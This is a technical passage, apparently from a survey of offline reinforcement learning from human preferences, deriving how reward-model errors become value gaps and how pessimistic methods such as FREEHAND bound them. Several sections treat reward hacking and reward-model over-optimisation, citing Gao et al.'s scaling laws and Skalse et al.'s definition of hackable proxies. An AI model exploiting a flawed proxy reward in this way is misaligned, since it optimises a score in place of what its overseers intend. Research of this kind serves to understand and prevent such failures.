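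Let $\delta(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)$ be the reward error, which is positive where the model predicts too much. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected return in predicted reward, in contrast to its true return $J(\pi)$. Changing the reward function doesn't change how a fixed policy acts or how the environment responds, so the trajectories keep the same probabilities and only the rewards along them differ:

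$$\begin{aligned}
\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) &= \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\hat r(s_t,a_t) - r(s_t,a_t)\big] \\
&= \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, \delta(s,a) \\
&= \sum_{s,a} \delta(s,a) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) \\
&= \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, \delta(s,a).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line writes out the expectation, the third swaps the order of the sums, and the last uses the definition of occupancy. The value error is therefore the mean reward error under the policy's occupancy, multiplied by the effective horizon. Liu and colleagues use the same identity to prove their guarantee for LEASE. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the model overestimates the reward by 0.2 in state-action pairs that make up 5% of the policy's occupancy, and is correct elsewhere, it overestimates the policy's value by $0.05 \times 0.2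 \times 100 = 1$.

Errors of opposite sign cancel in this average. If a policy spends half its time in pairs with an error of +0.2 and the other half in pairs with an error of −0.2, its value error is zero. A second policy that spends all its time in the +0.2 pairs has a value error of +20, even if the true reward is the same everywhere. An accurate value for one policy is therefore weak evidence that the reward model will be accurate for another. This matters for offline training, which always trains a new policy. McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that earlier work mostly judged learned rewards by the policies trained alongside them, and they study cases where the same rewards fail to train a new policy from scratch.

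The identity also holds from any single state-action pair. The error in $Q^\pi$ obeys the Bellman equation with $\delta$ in place of the reward, so a reward error at one pair also affects the values of earlier pairs from which the policy can reach it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, overestimating the reward by 1 at a pair that the policy visits once, 20 steps from now, raises the current value estimate by $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. If the policy stays at that pair from then on, the estimate rises by about 82.

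### The critic's own error

The offline learner does not know $\hat J(\pi)$ exactly. It estimates values with a critic, which makes errors of its own. Let $\hat Q$ be the critic's estimate for a policy $\pi$, and let $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ be the exact Q-function of $\pi$ under the predicted reward. The total error is then

$$\hat Q - Q^\pi = \underbrace{\big(\hat Q - Q^\pi_{\hat r}\big)}_{\text{estimating value}} + \underbrace{\big(Q^\pi_{\hat r} - Q^\pi\big)}_{\text{reward model}}.$$

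To put both parts in the same units, define the critic's one-step inconsistency,

$$e(s,a) = \hat Q(s,a) - \hat r(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s',a')\big].$$

It is zero wherever the critic satisfies the Bellman equation for the predicted reward. Subtracting that equation for $Q^\pi_{\hat r}$ shows that the estimation error is itself a Q-function, with $e$ as its reward. The critic's average error at the start of an episode is therefore

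$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, \big[e(s,a) + \delta(s,a)\big].$$

Training aims to reduce $e$ on the recorded transitions but uses no information about $\delta$. A critic that satisfies the Bellman equation everywhere still contains the whole reward error, so a low critic loss is not evidence that the rewards are right. More recorded transitions help reduce $e$, and more or better-chosen preference labels help reduce $\delta$.

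The two errors can also offset each other. For example, CQL's penalty tends to make $e$ negative for actions that are rare in the recordings. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mean $\delta$ of +0.05 would by itself produce an overestimate of 5, but a mean $e$ of −0.03 reduces it to 2. This offset is partly accidental, because the size of CQL's penalty does not depend on how uncertain the reward is.

### Three parts of the value gap

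So far the policy was fixed. The value gap compares two policies, the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the learned policy $\hat\pi$, and the second one depends on the reward model. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, split the gap by adding and subtracting the predicted returns of both policies:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{undervaluation of } \pi^*} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation shortfall}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overvaluation of } \hat\pi}.$$

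The undervaluation is the reward model's error on the optimal policy, with the sign reversed, and the overvaluation is the model's error on the learned policy. The optimisation shortfall is positive if the learned policy earns less predicted reward than the optimal policy, for instance because the recordings don't show how to reach the places with high predicted reward. If the learner finds a policy that maximises $\hat J$, the shortfall is zero or negative.

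Applying the value-error identity to both policies gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \big[d^{\hat\pi}(s,a) - d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big]\, \delta(s,a) + \text{shortfall}.$$

An error in the reward for a state-action pair affects the sum only if the optimal and learned policies visit that pair at different rates. If episodes cannot end early, a constant error $c$ across all pairs also cancels, because it contributes $-c/(1-\gamma)$ through the optimal policy and $+c/(1-\gamma)$ through the learned one.

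Errors that are much less regular can also cancel. If the reward model learns the optimal advantages $A^*$ instead of the rewards, its error is $\delta(s,a) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s)$, which can be tens of units at a single step. But the discounted errors telescope along a trajectory. Each $\gamma^{t+1} V^*(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only $-V^*(s_0)$ remains. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy has the same value error and the ranking of policies is unchanged. Multiplying every reward by ten also preserves the ranking, although it makes the value errors large. Small reward errors are sufficient for a good policy, but these examples show that they aren't necessary.

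How small is sufficient? Suppose that $|\delta(s,a)| \le \varepsilon$ for every pair and that $\hat\pi$ maximises the predicted return. Undervaluation and overvaluation are each at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the shortfall is at most zero, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the learned policy loses at most 2 out of a possible 100. No smaller general bound exists. In a task with one state, let the best action have a true reward of 0.5 and another action a true reward of $0.5 - 2\varepsilon$. If the model predicts $0.5 - \varepsilon$ for both, the learner may pick the worse one and lose exactly $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Adding a constant to every reward does not change the difference in value between two policies, so $2\varepsilon$ can be replaced by the difference between the largest and smallest reward errors.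 This version suits preference labels better because they do not determine the constant.

### A small average error and a bad policy

The uniform bound requires the reward error to be bounded at every state-action pair. Fitting a reward model only gives a low average error on the data, which is a much weaker guarantee because the model can still be badly wrong about pairs that are rare there.

In a problem with one state, two actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant reward of 1 gives a return of 10. The common action makes up 99% of the data, and the model correctly predicts its reward of 0.5. The rare action makes up the other 1%, and the model predicts a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. The mean absolute error on the data is $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$.

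| Policy | True return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the common action | 5 | 5 |
| Always the rare action | 0 | 10 |

The learner picks the rare action every time. Its predicted return is 10, but its true return is 0, the worst possible. The optimal policy's return is 5. The undervaluation of the optimal policy is $5 - 5 = 0$. The optimisation shortfall is $5 - 10 = -5$, which is negative because the learned policy scores higher on the learner's objective than the optimal policy does. The overvaluation of the learned policy is $10 - 0 = 10$. The three terms add up to the value gap of 5.

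The learned policy takes the rare action 100 times as often as the behaviour policy did, so a mean error of 0.01 on the data becomes a mean error of 1 under the learned policy. Multiplying by the effective horizon of 10 gives an error of 10 in the policy's estimated value. If the rare action made up one in a million transitions instead of one in a hundred, the mean error on the data would fall to 0.000001, but the value gap would still be 5.

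A test on held-out comparisons would hardly reveal the problem. Suppose people compare random pairs of single steps from this dataset and answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. Only about 2% of the pairs contrast the two actions, so the wrong reward model has an average cross-entropy of 0.6950 per comparison, close to the true reward's 0.6925. Such a model could plausibly arise by chance. Among 200 random comparisons, about four contrast the two actions. Because the true rewards differ by only 0.5, people would prefer the bad action in at least three of four such comparisons about 15% of the time.

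### Why optimisation finds overestimates

In the example, the error happened to be an overestimate of a bad action. Had the model predicted −1 for the same action, the error would have been just as large and the policy would have been optimal. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general bound that shows this asymmetry. It applies to any choice of an option by an imperfect score. For policies and predicted returns, it is

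$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \min_{\pi} \Big( \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)\big] + \big[J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi)\big] \Big) + \max_{\pi} \big( \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) \big).$$

The minimum is small as long as there is one good policy that the reward model does not undervalue much, but the maximum is small only if the model overvalues no policy by much. A large overestimate of a single policy can therefore make the guarantee too weak to be useful. In the two-action example, the minimum is −5 and the maximum is 10, so the bound equals the actual gap.

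Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks come close to this worst case. There are far more policies than data points, so many policies have very uncertain values, and an optimiser will probably find some that look much better than they are. Good policies are rare, so an overvalued policy is usually a bad one. Their argument concerns values that a learner estimates from recorded transitions and rewards, and it doesn't depend on neural networks. A learned reward adds another source of overestimates.

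Reward errors cause overvaluation even if they would average to zero at every pair over many repetitions of the labelling. The optimal policy does not depend on the labels, so its predicted return is right on average. The learned policy maximises predicted return, so its predicted return is at least that of the optimal policy in every repetition. Its average predicted return is therefore at least $J(\pi^*)$, which its true return cannot exceed, so the average overvaluation is at least as large as the average value gap. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation, because the learned policy and the errors depend on the same data. Their split of the value gap, for tasks with a fixed number of steps, uses the critic's inconsistency with the true reward. This inconsistency combines $e$ and $\delta$, so the effect is the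 same whether the overestimate starts in the critic or in the reward model.

How much harm this selection does depends on the kind of error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider the simplest case, in which the predicted score is the true score plus independent noise and both follow normal distributions. Among options with a given predicted score, the true score then lies above its mean by only a fraction

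$$\frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

of the predicted lead. With equal variances, half of any apparent advantage is noise. Choosing the best-looking of 1,000 policies, with true returns and errors that both have a standard deviation of 1, yields a predicted lead of about 4.6 and a true lead of 2.3. Choosing among 10,000 yields 5.4 and 2.7. The disappointment grows, but so does the true return, so searching harder still pays.

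The true return can fall when predicted rewards have much larger errors for some options than for others, and rare actions tend to have the larger errors. In principle, one remedy is to shrink each prediction toward the typical reward, and to shrink it more when less evidence supports it. If typical rewards are around 0.4, a rare action's predicted reward of 1, based on four comparisons, might shrink to 0.45, below the common action's well-supported 0.5. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses an ideal version of this remedy in a proof. The reward model in the proof predicts the average true reward given the labels, so its predicted return equals the true return on average for any policy that a learner derives from those labels. This requires a correct prior distribution over rewards, which a neural network trained on preference labels does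 not supply.

Another remedy is to estimate rewards pessimistically. If $\hat r$ never exceeds $r$, the learned policy cannot be overvalued, and Zhang and colleagues use this fact to remove overvaluation from their bound. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) also plan for the worst plausible rewards and transitions.

### When a small average error is enough

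Density ratios show what an average error on the data can guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_D$ be the mean absolute reward error on the data, and let $C_\pi$ be the concentrability coefficient of $\pi$, its largest density ratio. A policy spends at most $C_\pi$ times as much of its time in any pair as the data do, so its mean reward error is at most $C_\pi\, \varepsilon_D$. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the predicted return, the value gap satisfies

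$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{(C_{\pi^*} + C_{\hat\pi})\, \varepsilon_D}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the two-action example, $C_{\pi^*}$ is 1.01 and $C_{\hat\pi}$ is 100, so the bound is about 10 and guarantees nothing. If each action made up half of the data, both ratios would be at most 2, and the same mean error of 0.01 would guarantee a gap of at most 0.4. Because $\hat\pi$ depends on the reward errors, the bound is useful before training only if the data cover every policy the learner might choose.

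Liu and colleagues use a different ratio, the mean signed reward error under the policy divided by the mean signed reward error on the data. It also equals 100 here. It is smaller than the density ratio when the errors are harmless where the policy goes, but it becomes very large when positive and negative errors on the data cancel.

In a task with finitely many state-action pairs, all of which occur in the data, a low enough average error always guarantees a small gap. The error at a single pair can't exceed $\varepsilon_D/d^b(s,a)$, so every error becomes small as the average approaches zero. In the example, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.5 once $\varepsilon_D$ is below about 0.0005. In fact, a mean error below 0.005 is enough, because the learner goes wrong only if the rare action's predicted reward reaches that of the common one. A clear lead for the best action therefore lets training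 succeed despite larger errors.

This guarantee is of little use for a robot with continuous states, because most pairs never occur in the recordings and the reward model can be wrong on them without affecting its average error. Limiting the error on those pairs requires an assumption about how the model generalises. For example, if the reward is a linear function of a few known features, accurate predictions on some pairs determine the predictions on others.

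Limiting the policy is a more practical option. If the learner in the example may take the rare action at most 5% of the time, it will take it 5% of the time, because that raises the predicted return from 5 to 5.25, although the true return falls from 5 to 4.75. The reward model's error is unchanged, but the value gap is 0.25 instead of 5.

### Over-optimisation

A limit on the policy also limits what it can gain, so it matters how far training can safely go. Suppose a task has one state, three actions, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Action A has true and predicted reward 0.8. Action B has true reward 0.5 but predicted reward 1. Action C has true and predicted reward 0. The behaviour policy chose A 10% of the time, B 10%, and C 80%. The trained policy chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's share of the data times $e^{\beta \hat r}$, which is how IQL weights the recorded actions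 in this case.

| $\beta$ | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.1 |

At first, training replaces the useless action C with A and B, and both returns rise. Once C has almost disappeared, training can raise the predicted return only by replacing A with B, which lowers the true return. Aouad and colleagues cite a geometric explanation by Karwowski and others. The possible occupancies form a solid with flat faces, and training can raise both returns until it reaches a face on which the two rewards disagree. In this example, that face consists of the mixtures of A and B.

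*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return. It shows that proxies that merely simplify the true reward, for instance by leaving out some terms or ignoring fine distinctions, usually fail this test.

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of true reward in language models in 2022. Their study is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-3 models, but its design became standard. Collecting enough human labels to estimate the true reward would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on these labels, and a policy was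 then trained to maximise their scores. The researchers could therefore measure both the predicted and the "true" reward at every stage.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, two formulas described the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

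The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the formulas. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, which gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that $d$, which is four times the divergence at the peak. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then checked its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

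They link $\alpha$ to ordinary noise in the predictions, which reduces the gain from optimisation without turning it into a loss. They attribute the decline in gold reward, and so $\beta$, mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, the model may reward length well past the point where it helps. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

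Two of their results bear directly on offline training. A penalty on divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, and did not raise the gold reward available at a given divergence. They warn that this could depend on their training settings. The other result is a calculation of what fresh labels would be worth. If people label new answers in $k$ rounds, each covering a distance $d/k$, and the constants stay the same, the total gain is

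$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta\, d \log k.$$

The extra $\beta\, d \log k$ is the gain from judging the policy's new behaviour during training, which is impossible with a fixed dataset. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, and it can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold rewards. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not eliminate the over-optimisation.

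Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers suits a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

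$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

on average. The reasoning for the second part is short. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above the mean. If $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 38%. The useful divergence grows with $\log M$, so each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies about 2.3 more units of it.

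Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For each number of comparisons $M$, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this model's results do not distinguish the two rules, but a line in $M$ explained only 57.1%. With noise-free labels, the tests for the two larger models favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

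The slow growth is well supported for language models, but the formula needs to be applied carefully elsewhere. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about answers that weren't part of it, whereas the robot tasks worked with a few dozen labels because the reward model generalised. The theory also limits how far the true reward can rise but doesn't explain why it later falls. In sequential control, small changes accumulate. In the two-action example, raising the rare action's share from 1% to 5% produces a divergence of only 0.04 per step, but over 100 steps this adds up to 4, nearly as much as switching completely to the rare action in a one-step task.

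## What the comparisons must cover for the policy to be good

A small average reward error guarantees a small value gap if the data cover both the optimal policy and the learned one. The learned policy is harder to cover because nobody knows before training what it will do. Pessimism removes the need to cover it, so the data only have to cover the optimal policy.

### Predicted rewards that are never too high

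Suppose that $\hat r(s,a) \le r(s,a)$ for every state-action pair and that $\hat\pi$ maximises the predicted return. Then

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\hat\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi^*).$$

The left inequality holds because no prediction is too high, and the right one because no policy has a higher predicted return than $\hat\pi$. The value gap is therefore at most

$$J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi^*}(s,a)\,\big[r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)\big] \le \frac{C_{\pi^*}\,\varepsilon_D}{1-\gamma}.$$

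The bound no longer depends on how well the comparisons cover the learned policy. Underestimating the reward of state-action pairs that the optimal policy avoids cannot mislead the learner, however large the error.

In the two-action example, the common action makes up 99% of the data and has a reward of 0.5, while the rare action has a reward of 0 but a predicted reward of 1. Suppose we lower each prediction by a margin that is larger when there is less evidence, say 0.05 for the common action and 1.5 for the rare one. The predictions become 0.45 and −0.5, so the learner picks the common action. Because this action is optimal, the bound depends only on its margin and limits the gap to $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$.

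The same margins do harm if the rare action is the good one. If its true reward is 1, as the model predicted, the uncorrected model leads to the optimal policy, while the pessimistic model still favors the common action and loses 5 out of 10. Pessimism protects against overrated actions but can miss good ones that are rare in the data.

Preference labels leave an additive constant in the reward undetermined, so no number of comparisons can establish that $\hat r$ is below $r$. Comparisons can only bound the difference in reward between two behaviours. A pessimistic method for preferences therefore needs a fixed reference behaviour, and it scores each policy by the lowest plausible value of its reward minus the reference's.

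### Maximum likelihood and its pessimistic version

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that such a correction can determine whether the learned policy is good. They mainly study the one-step case and assume that the reward is $\theta^\top \phi(s,a)$, a weighted sum of known features. For a language model, the features could be the outputs of its second-to-last layer. They estimate the weights $\theta$ from $n$ comparisons by maximum likelihood, the usual Bradley–Terry fit. They prove that in one task with four actions, the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average for every $n > 1$. With high probability, the pessimistic version loses at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$.

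An example with three actions shows how this can happen. Let the true rewards be 1 for a good action G, 0 for a reference action R and −1 for a bad action X, and suppose we know that no action's reward differs from R's by more than 2. People compare G with R $n-1$ times and X with R once. X wins its only comparison with probability $\Phi(-1) \approx 0.27$. If it does, the likelihood increases with X's estimated reward, so the fit sets that estimate to the limit of 2. The estimate for G settles near 1, and the learner picks X. The average loss is therefore about $0.27 \times 2 = 0.54$, even if people compare G with R a million times.

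A pessimistic learner judges each action by the lowest plausible value of its lead over R. An action whose reward is 2 below R's would still win a single comparison 12% of the time, so one win is weak evidence that X isn't terrible. After 100 comparisons, G's lead over R has a standard error of about 0.23 and a lowest plausible value of around 0.5, so the learner picks G.

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let $x_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two actions in comparison $i$, and let $\Sigma = \frac1n \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. Write $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the average features of the actions that $\pi$ picks and $v$ for the reference features. Apart from a small term that keeps $\Sigma$ invertible, the score of a policy is

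$$(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top \hat\theta \;-\; w_n \sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\bar\phi_\pi - v)}.$$

The first term is the estimated lead over the reference. The second is a penalty for uncertainty, where $w_n$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ features. The value gap is at most a constant times the optimal policy's penalty. Up to a constant, provably no other method has a better worst-case guarantee.

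When the features only identify the actions, the penalty can be understood through an electrical circuit in which each action is a point and each comparison is a one-ohm resistor between two points. The penalty on an action's lead over the reference is proportional to the square root of the resistance between them. One hundred direct comparisons give a resistance of 0.01 ohms. If the action was compared only once with a third action, which was compared only once with the reference, the resistance is two ohms. If nobody compared any action in one group with any action in another, the resistance between the groups is infinite, and more comparisons within each group don't help. Good coverage here means many comparisons along short paths between the optimal action and the reference, not just many comparisons that include the optimal action.

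The choice of reference affects the size of the penalty. In an example from the same paper, the two actions have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first feature cancels in every comparison, so its weight remains unknown, and a penalty on either action's absolute reward grows without limit as the stabilising term shrinks. With the second action as the reference, the difference is $(0,1)$, which the comparisons measure. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

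One suggestion for neural networks, where this formula may be impractical, is to use CQL or IQL as approximate forms of pessimism. This works less well when the comparisons and the archive are separate datasets, because both algorithms avoid actions that are rare in the archive. An action that makes up a tenth of the archive but never appeared in a comparison gets little or no penalty, although its predicted reward is pure extrapolation.

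### FREEHAND: planning for the worst plausible reward

Zhan and colleagues' FREEHAND algorithm extends the idea to trajectories of $H$ steps and to reward models of any form. Returns are undiscounted, and the basic version assumes that the transition probabilities are known. The algorithm has three steps.

1. Find the reward function $\hat r$ with the highest likelihood among a class of candidates.
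2. Keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the highest one. These form the confidence set $\mathcal R$.
3. Choose the policy with the best worst-case lead over a reference distribution of trajectories,

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\, \min_{\tilde r \in \mathcal R}\, G(\pi, \tilde r), \qquad G(\pi, \tilde r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\tilde R(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\tilde R(\tau)\big],$$

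where $\tilde R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$ under the candidate $\tilde r$.

FREEHAND applies the worst case to the policy's whole return rather than to each step separately, which avoids unnecessary caution. In the earlier robot example, the labels show that reaching for a button and pressing it are together worth 1, but not how that value divides between them. If each reward is at least 0, the lowest plausible value of each step is 0, and adding these lower limits gives the whole sequence a value of 0. But every candidate reward function in the confidence set gives the sequence a value of 1, so FREEHAND does too.

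The guarantee compares $\hat\pi$ with any target policy $\pi$, which may be the optimal one. If the true reward $r$ is in the confidence set, then

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) &= G(\pi, r) - G(\hat\pi, r) \\
&\le G(\pi, r) - \min_{\tilde r \in \mathcal R} G(\hat\pi, \tilde r) \\
&\le G(\pi, r) - \min_{\tilde r \in \mathcal R} G(\pi, \tilde r).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because the true reward is one of the candidates in the minimum. The third holds because $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case of all policies. The remaining term is the error of a single candidate on the target policy, and it does not involve $\hat\pi$, just as in the case where every prediction was too low.

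The next step relates this error to the comparisons. Let $\Delta(\tau) = \tilde R(\tau) - R(\tau)$ be a candidate's total error on a trajectory. Comparisons limit the difference $\Delta(\tau^1) - \Delta(\tau^0)$ for pairs like those that people judged. The coefficient

$$C_r = \max_{\tilde r}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\Delta(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta(\tau)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[(\Delta(\tau^1) - \Delta(\tau^0))^2\big]}},$$

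or zero if this is negative, measures how much a candidate can underrate the target policy relative to its typical error on the judged pairs. With probability at least $1-p$, the guarantee is

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le C_r\, \kappa\, \sqrt{\frac{c\, \log(\mathcal N/p)}{n}}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the candidate class, and $\kappa$ is the factor that converts errors in preference frequencies into errors in return. For linear rewards with $d$ features, $\log \mathcal N$ grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

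$C_r$ depends on the candidates as well as the data. If they include every possible function of a trajectory, and the reference is the distribution of one trajectory in each pair, $C_r$ can be as large as the square root of the largest trajectory density ratio,

$$C_{\text{tr}} = \max_\tau \frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_{\text{data}}(\tau)}.$$

A smaller class can have a much smaller $C_r$, because what people said about one trajectory then limits the errors on others.

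If the target policy produces exactly the reference distribution, the numerator is zero and so is $C_r$. Zhan and colleagues therefore suggest using the recorded trajectories as the reference. With high probability, the learned policy is then at least as good as the recorded behaviour, even when there are too few comparisons to improve on it. Plain maximum likelihood, by contrast, can produce a policy much worse than the recorded behaviour.

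The worst-case planning step is computationally hard in general. A workable substitute replaces the confidence set with a penalty on unlikely rewards, then alternates between improving the policy and making the reward less favourable to it. It must sample trajectories from the current policy, so it needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment.

When the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND also builds a confidence set for the transition probabilities at each step and plans for the worst combination of rewards and transitions. The guarantee gains a second term,

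$$H\, r_{\max}\, C_P \sqrt{\frac{c\, \log(H \mathcal N_P/p)}{n}},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, $\mathcal N_P$ measures the size of the class of transition models, and $C_P$ measures how well the data cover the target policy's individual steps. Per-step coverage is enough for the transitions, even if the reward depends on the whole trajectory, because every recorded step shows directly which state came next. This term doesn't contain $\kappa$, so with a wide range of returns the reward term will usually dominate. The theorem learns transitions only from the judged trajectories, whereas in practice a large archive would supply many more.

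### Two operators who never mix their habits

Trajectory coverage is a demanding condition. If the recorded actions were chosen at random from two options at each of 20 steps, the density ratio is 2 for any particular action at any step, but $2^{20}$, about a million, for a particular sequence of 20 actions. It would be much better if the data only had to cover each step of the optimal policy. The largest density ratio of a state-action pair at any step, written $C_{\text{sa}}$, is 2 in this example.

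A small $C_{\text{sa}}$ is not always sufficient. Suppose a robot picks up a part and then fastens it, and can do each step quickly (a) or carefully (b). One operator always works quickly, the other always works carefully, and each supplies half of the recordings, so the archive contains only the sequences (a,a) and (b,b). The state before fastening is the same in both. Two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well. Reward 1 gives a point for a quick pick-up and a point for careful fastening, while reward 2 gives a point for each of the opposite choices.

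| Sequence | Share of recordings | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a,a) | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| (b,b) | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| (a,b) | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| (b,a) | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Each action appears in half of the recordings at each step, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$ for every sequence. But both recorded sequences have a return of 1 under either reward function, so each comparison is equally likely to favor either sequence, and even a million comparisons would not show whether (a,b) or (b,a) is best. Any policy's returns under the two reward functions add up to 2, so every learner falls at least 1 short of the best return of 2 under one of them.

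Pessimism does not solve this problem. The sequence (a,b) is either one point better or one point worse than the recordings, so its worst-case lead is −1. The recorded sequences have a lead of 0 in both cases, so FREEHAND picks one of them or a mixture with the same worst case. It does no worse than the operators, but it never finds the best sequence.

Zhan and colleagues use the same construction, with the action names swapped at one step, to prove their impossibility result for whole-trajectory judgements. Their data contain two sequences that differ only in the last two actions. For rewards that may depend on the whole trajectory, they also prove a lower bound that scales as $\sqrt{(C_{\text{tr}}-1)/n}$ for large $n$. Its dependence on coverage nearly matches that of FREEHAND's guarantee.

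Scoring each step would solve the operators' problem, because the recordings contain each action at each step. Some assumptions about the reward would also solve it. For example, if an action had to earn the same reward at both steps, (a,a) or (b,b) would always be among the best sequences, and comparing them would show which is better. The problem comes from combining whole-trajectory judgements with a flexible reward model and recordings in which particular choices at different steps always occur together.

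### Why one Markov policy is enough

Two later papers reach a far more favourable conclusion. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that per-step coverage does suffice for learning from whole-trajectory scores or comparisons, at the cost of factors that grow polynomially with $H$. Ren and Xie, in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), sharpen the result. When each trajectory comes with a noisy but unbiased score of its total reward, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, their algorithm has a value gap of order

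$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}}{n}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and approximation errors. Here $C_{\text{sa}}$ refers to the optimal policy only.

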